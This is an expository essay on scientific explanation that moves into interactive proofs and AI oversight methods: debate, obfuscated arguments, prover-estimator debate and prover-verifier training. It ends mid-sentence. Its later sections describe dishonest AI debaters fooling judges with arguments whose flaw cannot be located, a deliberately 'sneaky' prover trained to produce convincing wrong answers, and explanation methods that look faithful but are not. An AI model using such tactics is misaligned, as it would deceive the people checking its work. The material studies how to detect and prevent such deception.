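Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), reaches a similar position by looking at how scientists work. He holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility in this sense depends on both the theory and the scientists' skills, so two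 groups can disagree about whether a theory is intelligible without either being mistaken. The number theorist sees at a glance that √12 is irrational and √144 is not, while the student, who has to work through the proof again, has understood less of it.

Achinstein requires the speaker to believe that the explanation is correct. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, thinks this requirement is too strict. He cites a video series in which experts explain one subject at five levels, from a child's to a fellow expert's. At the lowest levels, the experts simplify and sometimes say things they believe are false. Gaszczyk argues that the children still gain some understanding, and that an explanation is proper as long as it puts its audience in a position to understand.

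People often teach by fitting an explanation to its audience, but this can mislead the receiver. Suppose a sender explains to a child that √2 is irrational because its decimals go on for ever without a pattern. This is adequate until she meets 0.101001000100001…, which has an obvious pattern but is irrational because no block of its digits repeats for ever. If she cannot check what she hears, she cannot tell a deliberate simplification from a mistake. The sender can reduce this problem by telling her that the explanation is simplified.

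### Does this make explanation subjective?

Critics of Hempel often complained that he had neglected the "pragmatic" character of explanation. Achinstein's *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1984) points out that neither the critics nor the defenders of the standard models always made clear what they meant by "pragmatic". If it means only that speakers should suit their words to their listeners, Hempel could agree. The dispute is over whether listeners' interests and beliefs help determine what explains what.

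Philip Kitcher and Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory accepts too many answers as explanations. In their example, an astrologer explains why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The topic is his death on that day. The contrast class contains his death on each other day of the year and his survival into 1964. The relevance relation is the influence of the stars, and the answer is a true description of the sky at the time of his birth.

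Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with rival answers. The astrologer's answer does very well on all three. Astronomical records make its description of the sky practically certain. Someone who accepts a suitable astrological theory will think that the arrangement of the sky made death on that day far more likely than on any other, and that no rival answer could do better.

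Van Fraassen did not intend this. He writes elsewhere in the book that only what is scientifically relevant can be relevant to an explanation, but his formal definition puts no restriction on *R*. Requiring *R* to be a genuine relation of relevance would mean saying which relations are genuine, and that brings back the problems about laws and causes that context was supposed to settle. Salmon makes the same complaint about Achinstein's theory. Nobody can know that Nero fiddled because he was happy unless his happiness really had something to do with his fiddling, and Achinstein does not say what that connection is.

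Defenders of the audience's role can reply by separating the explanatory facts from accounts of them. Alberto Coffa, another philosopher in Salmon's history, held that the explanation of an event is whatever produced it, and that it exists even if nobody describes it. On this view, the facts are the same for everyone, and only the adequacy of an account varies between audiences. Achinstein's distinction between correct and good explanations can support a similar reply.

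The reply rebuts the charge of subjectivity, although context does more than set the level of difficulty. It also determines which question the speaker is answering, as the doctor and the town planner show. Once the question is fixed, the correctness of the answer does not depend on the audience. The astrologer's explanation is wrong even if a listener who believes in astrology is entirely satisfied with it.

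An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong. A child may accept that √2 is irrational because a calculator shows 1.414213562, with no repeating pattern. By that test 1/17 would also be irrational, since its decimals start to repeat only after sixteen places.

### What the audience brings

An explanation has to start from concepts the audience already has or can quickly learn. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about communication between people and machines, Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means something between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. That description gives an outsider a rough idea, but Kim thinks really understanding the word would take a good deal of knowledge about Korean culture.

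Background knowledge matters as much as vocabulary. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the gap between what an audience already accepts and what the speaker wants to establish "inferential distance". He suggested that in small bands of hunter-gatherers everyone knew much the same things, so a speaker was rarely more than a step or two from being understood. People today still expect the distance to be short, and when an explanation fails they tend to conclude that the listener is stupid or stubborn. The evolutionary story is speculative, but even if it is wrong, a speaker has to start from something the audience already accepts and supply every step from there.

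The gap an explanation must close depends on the speaker and the audience, not on the subject. A number theorist goes from "*a*² is even" to "*a* is even" without noticing a step, a student needs a line of working, and a child cannot follow it. Sometimes a different argument makes the explanation shorter. The tile argument uses no algebra, so the child can follow it without learning most of what the student already knows.

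Some explanations are short because the audience already knows almost everything it needs. Gaszczyk repeats an example in which a person arrives late for work and says "Traffic" to a colleague. The colleague understands because she knows about roads, commuting and rush hours. A visitor from a place without cars would need a much longer explanation.

An audience's time limits how much it can take in, and its purpose determines how much it needs. A carpenter who wants a diagonal brace for a frame one metre square does not need the proof. If she asks why the plan gives the length as 99/70 of a metre, she needs to know that the diagonal is √2 times the side and that this fraction is wrong by less than a tenth of a millimetre. That explanation is complete for her, but it leaves out the proof, which is the only part that interests the student.

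Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call an AI system explainable to a given audience if it produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Users, the developers who repair the system and the regulators who inspect it may therefore each need a different explanation. The definition is useful because anyone who applies it has to specify the audience. Its weakness is that a system can meet it by giving reasons that are easy to understand but did not produce the output.

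### What the sender needs

A sender cannot explain reasons that it has no access to. Michael Polanyi summed up his idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is the cyclist, who keeps her balance by steering in the direction she starts to fall. She usually cannot say that she does this, and may sincerely give a learner the wrong explanation. Similarly, an experienced doctor may correctly sense that a patient is seriously ill, but any reasons she gives may be ones she made up afterwards.

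A similar problem can arise when engineers build a separate tool to explain an AI system. Kim describes methods that score each pixel in a picture by how much it contributed to the system's prediction, for instance that the picture shows a bird. In 2018 Kim and others randomised a trained network's internal settings, which made its predictions meaningless, but the explanations looked almost the same as before. They looked clear but could have had little to do with how the network made its predictions. Later work by Kim's group showed that a prediction may still depend on a pixel that some of these methods score as zero.

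The sender also needs a fair idea of what the receiver knows. Economists coined the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty informed people have in imagining what it is like not to know something. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythms of familiar songs on a table. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. They heard only knocking, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads. An expert who writes "clearly" in a proof may likewise be overestimating what the reader can follow.

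The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the occasion requires but no more. A single text about the square root of 2 cannot meet this last expectation for all three audiences, because a text with too little information for the child already has too much for the number theorist.

Finally, the sender must want the receiver to understand. A tax adviser who explains everything may lose a client. The adviser can instead leave the rules sounding mysterious, without lying, and charge for the same advice next year.

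A speaker can want to be understood without believing what she says. Gaszczyk imagines Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution at a university because she recognises a duty to present the best available science. She knows the theory thoroughly, and her students come to understand it. Under Achinstein's second condition, she is not explaining evolution, because she thinks her answers are false. This seems too strict, since for her students, her explanations are as good as those of a colleague who says the same things and believes them.

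When a receiver says "I don't follow", either the sender or the receiver may be at fault. Trying another sender can show which. For example, if a different teacher succeeds with the same child in the same time, the first teacher was at fault. If many good teachers fail, the child probably lacks something that none of them could supply in the time they had.

### Are some truths beyond any explanation?

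In the extreme case, even an able and willing sender could not make the receiver understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and do what the ants would want. The ants stand for humans, and the people for an AI system far more intelligent than humans. In one version, the people may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus wipes out many colonies. In another version, people breed anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them beside the nests. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them even afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

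The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that there are properties humans cannot grasp. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Rats cannot grasp much of what people understand, and he sees no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. His main candidate for a property closed to humans is whatever links the brain to consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through the senses. Neither source reveals what the other does, and McGinn argues that no concept built from either will explain the link.

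The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people can understand anything that has an explanation. If another mind surpassed ours only in speed and memory, people could make up the difference with computers. If it surpassed ours in some deeper way, part of the world would be permanently closed to human reason, and Deutsch regards believing that as little different from believing in the supernatural. He relies on the result that any general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another can.

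However, the 584-move chess win shows that people can carry out a program without understanding it. Deutsch could answer that his claim covers only things that have explanations, and that the win may have none beyond the table itself. But that would make his claim very hard to test, because whenever people fail to understand something, he could say that it has no explanation or that they need more time. McGinn's claim is no easier to test, because repeated failure over a long time is consistent with both a permanent limit and slow progress.

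The comparison with ants may also exaggerate the gap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn that animals cannot understand the questions either, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. An ant likewise cannot wonder what a fungus is. This is a fair point about known mysteries, but it does not address Conitzer's main worry about possibilities that nobody has thought of and that human concepts fit poorly.

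Conitzer considers the idea that language, culture and help from AI might let people keep learning without limit. He finds it more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near the maximum, but doubts that anyone can be confident of it. He mentions quantum physics as evidence for a limit, since people still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. This evidence is weak because physicists can explain many quantum effects and apply those explanations to new cases, even if nothing in ordinary life resembles what they describe.

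Kim and colleagues ran a small test in chess, using real concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another program, which ruled out 96%, and that seemed new to human play. Grandmasters chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions. All of them improved, some significantly. In one position, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, with no immediate gain, to dominate the board much later. The grandmasters could make sense of this in hindsight.

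There were also concepts that none of the players learned. These may still be learnable, since the researchers offered no explanation beyond AlphaZero's moves, and Kim says that coaches can spend months or years teaching such players one new thing. The gains also do not prove that the players grasped AlphaZero's ideas. The researchers compared each player's results with that player's earlier ones, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

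For most receivers the limit is time. Suppose the explanation of a result rests on 30,000 ideas that are new to the receiver, and each takes three hours to learn. Learning them all would take 90,000 hours, or 45 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A person could understand any part of the explanation, but hardly anyone could finish it within a working life. Thirty people could each learn a thirtieth of it in eighteen months, but none of them would understand the result, and each would have to take the other twenty-nine parts on trust.

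## What mathematics says a weaker party can check

A receiver who will never have time to understand a result may still be able to check it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how much a weak party, the verifier, can check with help from a strong party, the prover, that it doesn't trust. They measure weakness by computing time. They consider a verifier practical if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the cube. If a question of 20 symbols takes one second, a question of 60 symbols takes 27 seconds when the work grows with the cube of the length, but about 35,000 years when each extra symbol doubles the work.

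### Certificates

A certificate is extra material, sent with an answer, that makes the answer easy to check. For example, suppose a sender claims that a traveller can visit 30 towns once each and return home, using only the direct roads on a map. The route is a certificate, because the receiver can check it by ticking off 30 towns and looking up 30 roads. If the sender is lying or mistaken, the receiver will find a missing road or town. Without the route, she might have to try up to 4.4 × 10³⁰ tours. Likewise, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8051 is not prime.

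A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if there is a polynomial-time test *V* such that the answer for a case *x* is yes exactly when some certificate *w* of polynomial length makes *V*(*x*, *w*) true. The definition sets no limit on how hard it is to find *w*.

It also works only when the answer is yes. If no route through the 30 towns exists, a list of all the failed tours would be far too long to send, and nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every such map. Most researchers believe there isn't one, but nobody has proved it.

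### The colour-blind receiver

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the full version of a 1985 paper, gave the verifier two new powers, to question the prover and to toss coins that the prover does not see. The drawback is a very small chance of error.

In a common illustration, a sender tells a colour-blind receiver that one of two otherwise identical balls is red and the other green. The balls look the same to him. He holds one in each hand and shows them to the sender, then puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin. He swaps the balls only if it lands heads. He then shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

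If the balls differ in colour, the sender can see whether the receiver swapped them and answers correctly every time. If they are the same colour, they look the same to her either way, so however clever she is, she has a one-in-two chance of being right in each round. The chance that a false claim survives *k* rounds is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 after twenty.

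Here the receiver accepts correct outputs at a rate *t* of 1 and incorrect outputs at a rate *f* of 2⁻²⁰, so passing the test multiplies the odds that the claim is true by more than a million. A receiver who first put the odds at a thousand to one against the claim would then put them at about a thousand to one in favour.

The test depends on the receiver's choices being random and hidden from the sender. If he makes up the choices himself instead of flipping a coin, and leaves the balls in place 70% of the time, a cheat who always answers "no" passes all twenty rounds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. If she can see his hands in a mirror, the test is worthless. The balls must also be identical apart from colour, because a sender who has noticed a scratch on one of them can pass without seeing any difference in colour.

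### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof has to meet two conditions, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), call completeness and soundness:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability close to 1, whatever the prover does.

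In the ball test, these probabilities are exactly 1 and 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Neither completeness nor soundness implies the other, since a verifier could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

Soundness is a strong condition because it must hold whatever the prover does. Someone who knows how an ordinary check works can defeat it, but a cheating prover in the ball test gains nothing from knowing the whole procedure, and *f* is still 2⁻ᵏ. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. Trained AI systems rarely offer such a firm guarantee, and *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses relaxed versions of both conditions in its experiments.

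The receiver learns less from a failed test than from a passed one. If the sender answers wrongly, the balls may be the same colour, or she may be colour-blind too.

The same test settles the mathematical question of whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six links, with two links at every point, but no relabelling turns one into the other. This is easy to see with six points, but with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings to rule out.

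If two graphs are isomorphic, the relabelling that turns one into the other is a certificate. If they are not, nobody knows of a short certificate that always exists, but there is an interactive proof. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random and asks the prover which graph it started from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but can only guess if they are, because shuffled copies of the two then look exactly alike. Goldreich and colleagues pointed out that nobody had previously known an efficient way to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic.

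### Convinced but none the wiser

After twenty rounds, the colour-blind receiver has excellent reason to believe that the balls differ in colour, but he still can't see any difference. He doesn't know which ball is red, and he couldn't sort a third ball. In this report's terms, the claim is correct and he has checked it, but he doesn't understand it. The sender also gave him no reasoning to follow.

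He also can't convince anyone else. If he shows a friend a written record of the twenty rounds, the friend may suspect that he and the sender agreed on the answers beforehand. He could even have written the record by himself, by tossing a coin twenty times and writing the right answer after each toss.

The exact definition of a zero-knowledge proof rests on this last fact. A proof is zero-knowledge if, for every true claim, a program that never talks to the prover can produce conversation records that no efficient test can tell from real ones. The verifier then learns nothing except that the claim is true, because he could have worked out anything else from the program's records instead.

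The definition has to cover verifiers who cheat, and the ball test does not meet it. The receiver could secretly replace one of the two balls with one of his own and learn something about that ball's colour from the sender's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues found the same kind of leak in their first example, which used large numbers instead of balls, and designed a version without the leak.

Goldreich and colleagues then proved that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided secure encryption exists. They used map colouring, where a sender claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, she shuffles the three colours at random, colours the map and covers every country. The receiver picks one border, and she uncovers the two countries on either side of it.

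If she has no valid colouring, at least one border separates two countries of the same colour. On a map with 50 borders, the receiver has at least a 1 in 50 chance of picking such a border in each round, so the chance that he fails to catch her in 700 rounds is less than one in a million. If she does have a valid colouring, he sees only two different colours picked at random in each round, and learns nothing about the rest of the map. Mathematicians can translate any NP problem into a map of this kind, so a sender could prove that a route through the 30 towns exists without revealing any of its roads.

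### How far one prover can go

Building on work by several others, Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem, published in 1992, is usually written IP = PSPACE. The problems it covers include deciding who wins a game such as Go with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. They also include confirming the negative answers that certificates could not prove, so a prover can convince a verifier through interaction that no route through the towns exists.

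The method turns the claim into a series of claims about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 10 agree for at most ten values of *x*. Suppose the prover sends a false polynomial of this kind, and the verifier picks *x* at random from a million values. The chance that the false polynomial matches the true one there is at most 1 in 100,000. If they don't match, the prover has to defend a false claim about a single value, which is a slightly smaller problem. The verifier repeats the step until the remaining claim is simple enough to check directly. Over 100 steps, the chance that the prover gets away with a false claim is at most 1 in 1,000.

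The theorem assumes a precise claim about a defined calculation and, in general, a prover that can do an astronomical amount of work. Later researchers reduced the prover's work to polynomial time for narrower classes of problem, so that a customer can check a calculation done by an untrusted server.

Removing the need for a precise claim is harder. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Whether a clause is ambiguous depends on human judgement, which the verifier has to treat as a black box, meaning it can get answers to its questions but cannot see how they were produced. The paper points out that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a black box. The method used to prove IP = PSPACE needs a polynomial for every step of the calculation, and nobody can write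 one for a lawyer's judgement that a clause is ambiguous.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaced the polynomials with a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and whatever one gains the other loses.

In the paper's example, the debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge considers only the dispute about the passport, without comparing beaches, climates or prices. If both debaters play as well as they can, the answer depends on the passport, because either would have raised a better point if there had been one.

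To see how powerful this could be, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time test.

| What happens | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | The test says yes | P |
| Alice makes one statement | Some statement passes the test | NP |
| Alice makes a statement and Bob replies | Some statement passes whatever the reply | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
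| They alternate for a polynomial number of turns | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

Debate therefore covers the same class of problems as Shamir's theorem. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the result for debate still holds when the calculation consults a black box. This is why researchers who want to use human judgement turned to two provers.

A judge can settle a long argument by checking one disputed step. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172, and Bob disputes her claim. The judge asks her for the count in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 up, so for her total to add up, she has to give a false count for at least one half, say 76 for the upper one. Bob points to that half, she splits it again, and after ten halvings her false claim is about whether a single number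 is prime. The judge only has to do some additions and test that one number. A range up to about a trillion takes 40 halvings.

That last test is decisive because Bob had every chance to steer the dispute towards a false step, if there was one. Without him, a judge who tested one random number out of a trillion would learn almost nothing about the total. If Bob is incompetent or secretly helping Alice, the judge has only checked one number.

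Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of about a billion operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob names one that he says is wrong, which takes 30 bits because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. The judge reads those 30 bits, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, 33 bits in all. For a calculation with *s* operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they don't measure the effort of understanding what the disputed step means.

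All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that experiments must determine whether this is true in a particular setting, and that the comparisons with complexity classes are only analogies.

### Flaws that nobody can find

While running debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could defeat an honest one by giving a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. In *Debate update* (2020), they called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

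They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can argue that it has no factor below some number *X* and no factor above *X*. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which. Guessing doesn't help, because the dishonest debater will split the range again, and reaching an actual factor would take about a thousand correct guesses in a row. A debater who could reliably pick the right half could factor the number.

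If a judge distrusts every argument whose author cannot rule out a hidden flaw, a dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a good argument by saying that it probably contains a mistake he cannot locate. Suppose that one argument has a million true steps and another has 999,999 true steps and one false one. A judge who checks 1,000 random steps of the second argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, she sees only true steps, as she would in the first argument.

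Barnes and Christiano did not think that RSA-2048 would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that large numbers are hard to factor. They were more worried by the physics questions in their debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments and saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant statement that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that the statement is true and supports his answer, then repeats this with other statements. After ten such statements, about five are likely to be false, but he does not know which five, and he can make his conclusion depend on all ten.

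The earlier results avoided this problem by assuming debaters of unlimited power, who could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They doubt that many important decisions rest on such arguments. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson, step by step, in a reasonable time. An expert's reasons may be compact but depend on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks. Spelling them out in ordinary terms may make the argument so long that even the expert could no longer find a mistake in it.

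### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to require the whole argument in writing. In the doubly-efficient debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023), Alice writes out every step in a form that a person could judge. Bob reads the argument and points to a step he says is wrong, and a human judges only that step. Bob's work in finding a flaw grows with the length of the text, and he doesn't have to factor anything.

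"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the calculation is, so a person checking a contract of any length would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences. The result also holds for human judges who do not always give the same answer to the same question, as long as the protocol can repeat questions and use the majority answer.

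This is a strong result for any argument that somebody can write out in full. A dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors loses, because she could never write a complete argument, which would have to cover every possible factor. But a debater who is right also loses if she has no feasible way to put her reasons in human terms. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this case, in which an argument that is short in a form that an AI system can judge may be too long to produce in a form that people can judge.

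### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debates short but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a statement a human can judge. Alice gets a reward proportional to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and a penalty if she is wrong.

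Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the conclusion is false and gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose also that a human could settle any of these claims immediately. If Alice says one of Bob's estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. The average is also zero if she says the estimate is too high. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about which claim is false.

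The soundness proof shows that, on average over the questions asked, Bob can prevent Alice from profiting by lying, with a program not too much larger than hers. However, the size of Bob's program grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each stage. This factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for building him requires knowing the right answers, so developers could not follow it and would have to hope that training finds something as good.

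Completeness needs a further assumption, called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. Suppose a conclusion rests on a majority of 300 studies, 200 of which show that a drug works. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random 50 are wrong, each of the 200 has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 1,000 essential steps, a single mistake makes the conclusion fail. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that step, so *ρ* is 1,000.

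An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can find a stable argument. The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. The judge therefore cannot confirm some answers that both debaters know are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use estimates for the rest.

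The earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem. The paper's last three authors found the error and corrected it in a version from July 2026.

### Going back to one prover

Chen and colleagues (July 2026) object that debate needs two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, and that one of them must tell the truth. They return to a single prover and ask when it can convince a verifier that a calculation is correct if the calculation relies on human judgement or some other black box. Earlier researchers had proved that no method works for all such calculations. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million human answers, the verifier has to check them all.

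Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can check a calculation by checking only a sample of the answers it depends on, if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of those answers change. Suppose a result would survive any 5% of the answers being wrong. A prover who wants to change it has to falsify more than 5% of them, and a verifier who checks 100 answers at random has less than a 0.6% chance of missing every false one. Their protocols also have to make sure that the prover asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. They argue that robustness is a natural condition, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistaken answer could overturn would not mean much.

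Assuming robustness is reasonable for a survey of medical studies, but not for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Their second setting does not need robustness, but it requires the black box to be a low-degree polynomial. Researchers can put a database into that form, though not a person's judgement.

Stability, robustness and the conclusion of Barnes and Christiano all imply much the same limit on what a weak receiver can check. The receiver can check a long argument that nobody writes out in full if the argument still holds despite some errors. If every step is essential and no one can produce the full text, none of these methods is guaranteed to help.

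### Truths with no short proof

Some truths have no proof that anyone could write out, at least from a given set of axioms. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger logical system can shorten the proofs of some theorems by more than any computable function one cares to name. Logicians call this the speed-up theorem. To see how a proof can be unavoidably long, take a system of axioms *S* that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements. Gödel's techniques make it possible to write a sentence *G* in the language of *S* that amounts to this:

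"This sentence has no proof in *S* with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If *S* had a proof of *G* with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, *G* would be false. But *S* proves only true statements, so there is no such proof, and *G* is true. *G* also has a proof in *S*, which consists of checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of *G*. Any proof of *G* in *S* needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to write them with.

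The argument that *G* is true takes only a few lines because it assumes that *S* proves only true statements, which *S* itself cannot prove. A receiver who accepts this assumption can check *G* in a few minutes, but one who insists on a proof from the axioms of *S* can never check it. Whether a receiver can check a claim can therefore depend on what they are willing to assume, as well as on their time, skill and tools.

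Debate would not help the stricter receiver in practice. Debaters with unlimited power could dispute a proof of that length by focusing on a single step, but no real debater could know what the steps are. However, logicians constructed *G* to make this point, and nobody knows how many of the truths people care about are like it.

### Claims with no formal statement

These theorems require a statement about a defined calculation, and many claims are not of that kind. "This contract is fair" is one example, and no one can list in advance the contracts for which it is true. Debate deals with such claims by treating human judgement as the standard. The theorems then guarantee agreement with what people would conclude if they judged every step carefully, which may differ from the truth. If people reliably misjudge some kind of step, a debater can win by exploiting the mistake, even under a perfect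 protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their method leaves open.

The debate also has to end with a statement that somebody can judge now. Two advisers arguing about which tree species to plant can narrow their dispute to the soil on the hillside, which the landowner can have tested. But they may instead narrow it to the rainfall forty years from now, which she can't yet check.

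## Experiments that train models to be checkable

The theorems about provers and verifiers guarantee nothing about a language model, because it learns from examples instead of following a protocol. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to write answers that a weaker party can check. Kirchner and colleagues started this line of work at OpenAI in 2024 with an experiment on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. These problems suit the purpose because the researchers know the right answers and almost any adult can judge a clearly written solution.

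### Right answers in unreadable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get answers right. The model wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and a program rewarded it if its answer matched the known one. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

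The researchers measured the damage by showing human contractors solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones from the original model, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model often got wrong, where a check would be most useful.

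The reward depended only on the final answer, so the only thing discouraging bad writing was a small penalty for drifting from the model's original style. However, the test may exaggerate how unreadable the solutions were. Some of the drop in the contractors' accuracy may come from length alone, since few people can read several solutions to a problem in 45 seconds. The contractors also had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, while the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A contractor who reasonably rejected a garbled solution with the right answer would therefore have been marked wrong.

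### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model to be checkable as well as correct. They adapted completeness and soundness to language models. A prover is checkable by a verifier if:

- for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it
- the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A prover "of the same kind" has the same size and architecture and the same sort of training. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model needs to know only that models like it cannot fool the verifier. In the experiments, the researchers accepted a weaker standard than the definition sets, with a prover that is usually right and a verifier that withstands a limited range of attacks.

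They used a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier, and trained them on separate halves of the problems. The prover has two roles, and its instructions tell it which to play. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role it should write convincing solutions that are wrong. Each round of training has three steps:

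1. The verifier reads correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. If two scores differ by *d*, the method treats 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ) as the probability that the solution with the higher score is the correct one. A difference of 2 therefore stands for a probability of 88%.
2. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem in one of its roles. The verifier scores them, and the prover's reward depends on the score and on whether the answer is right.
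3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as much as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, return both models to their original state and start again.

A trick that worked in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another.

Let *s* be the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for its batch. The rewards are:

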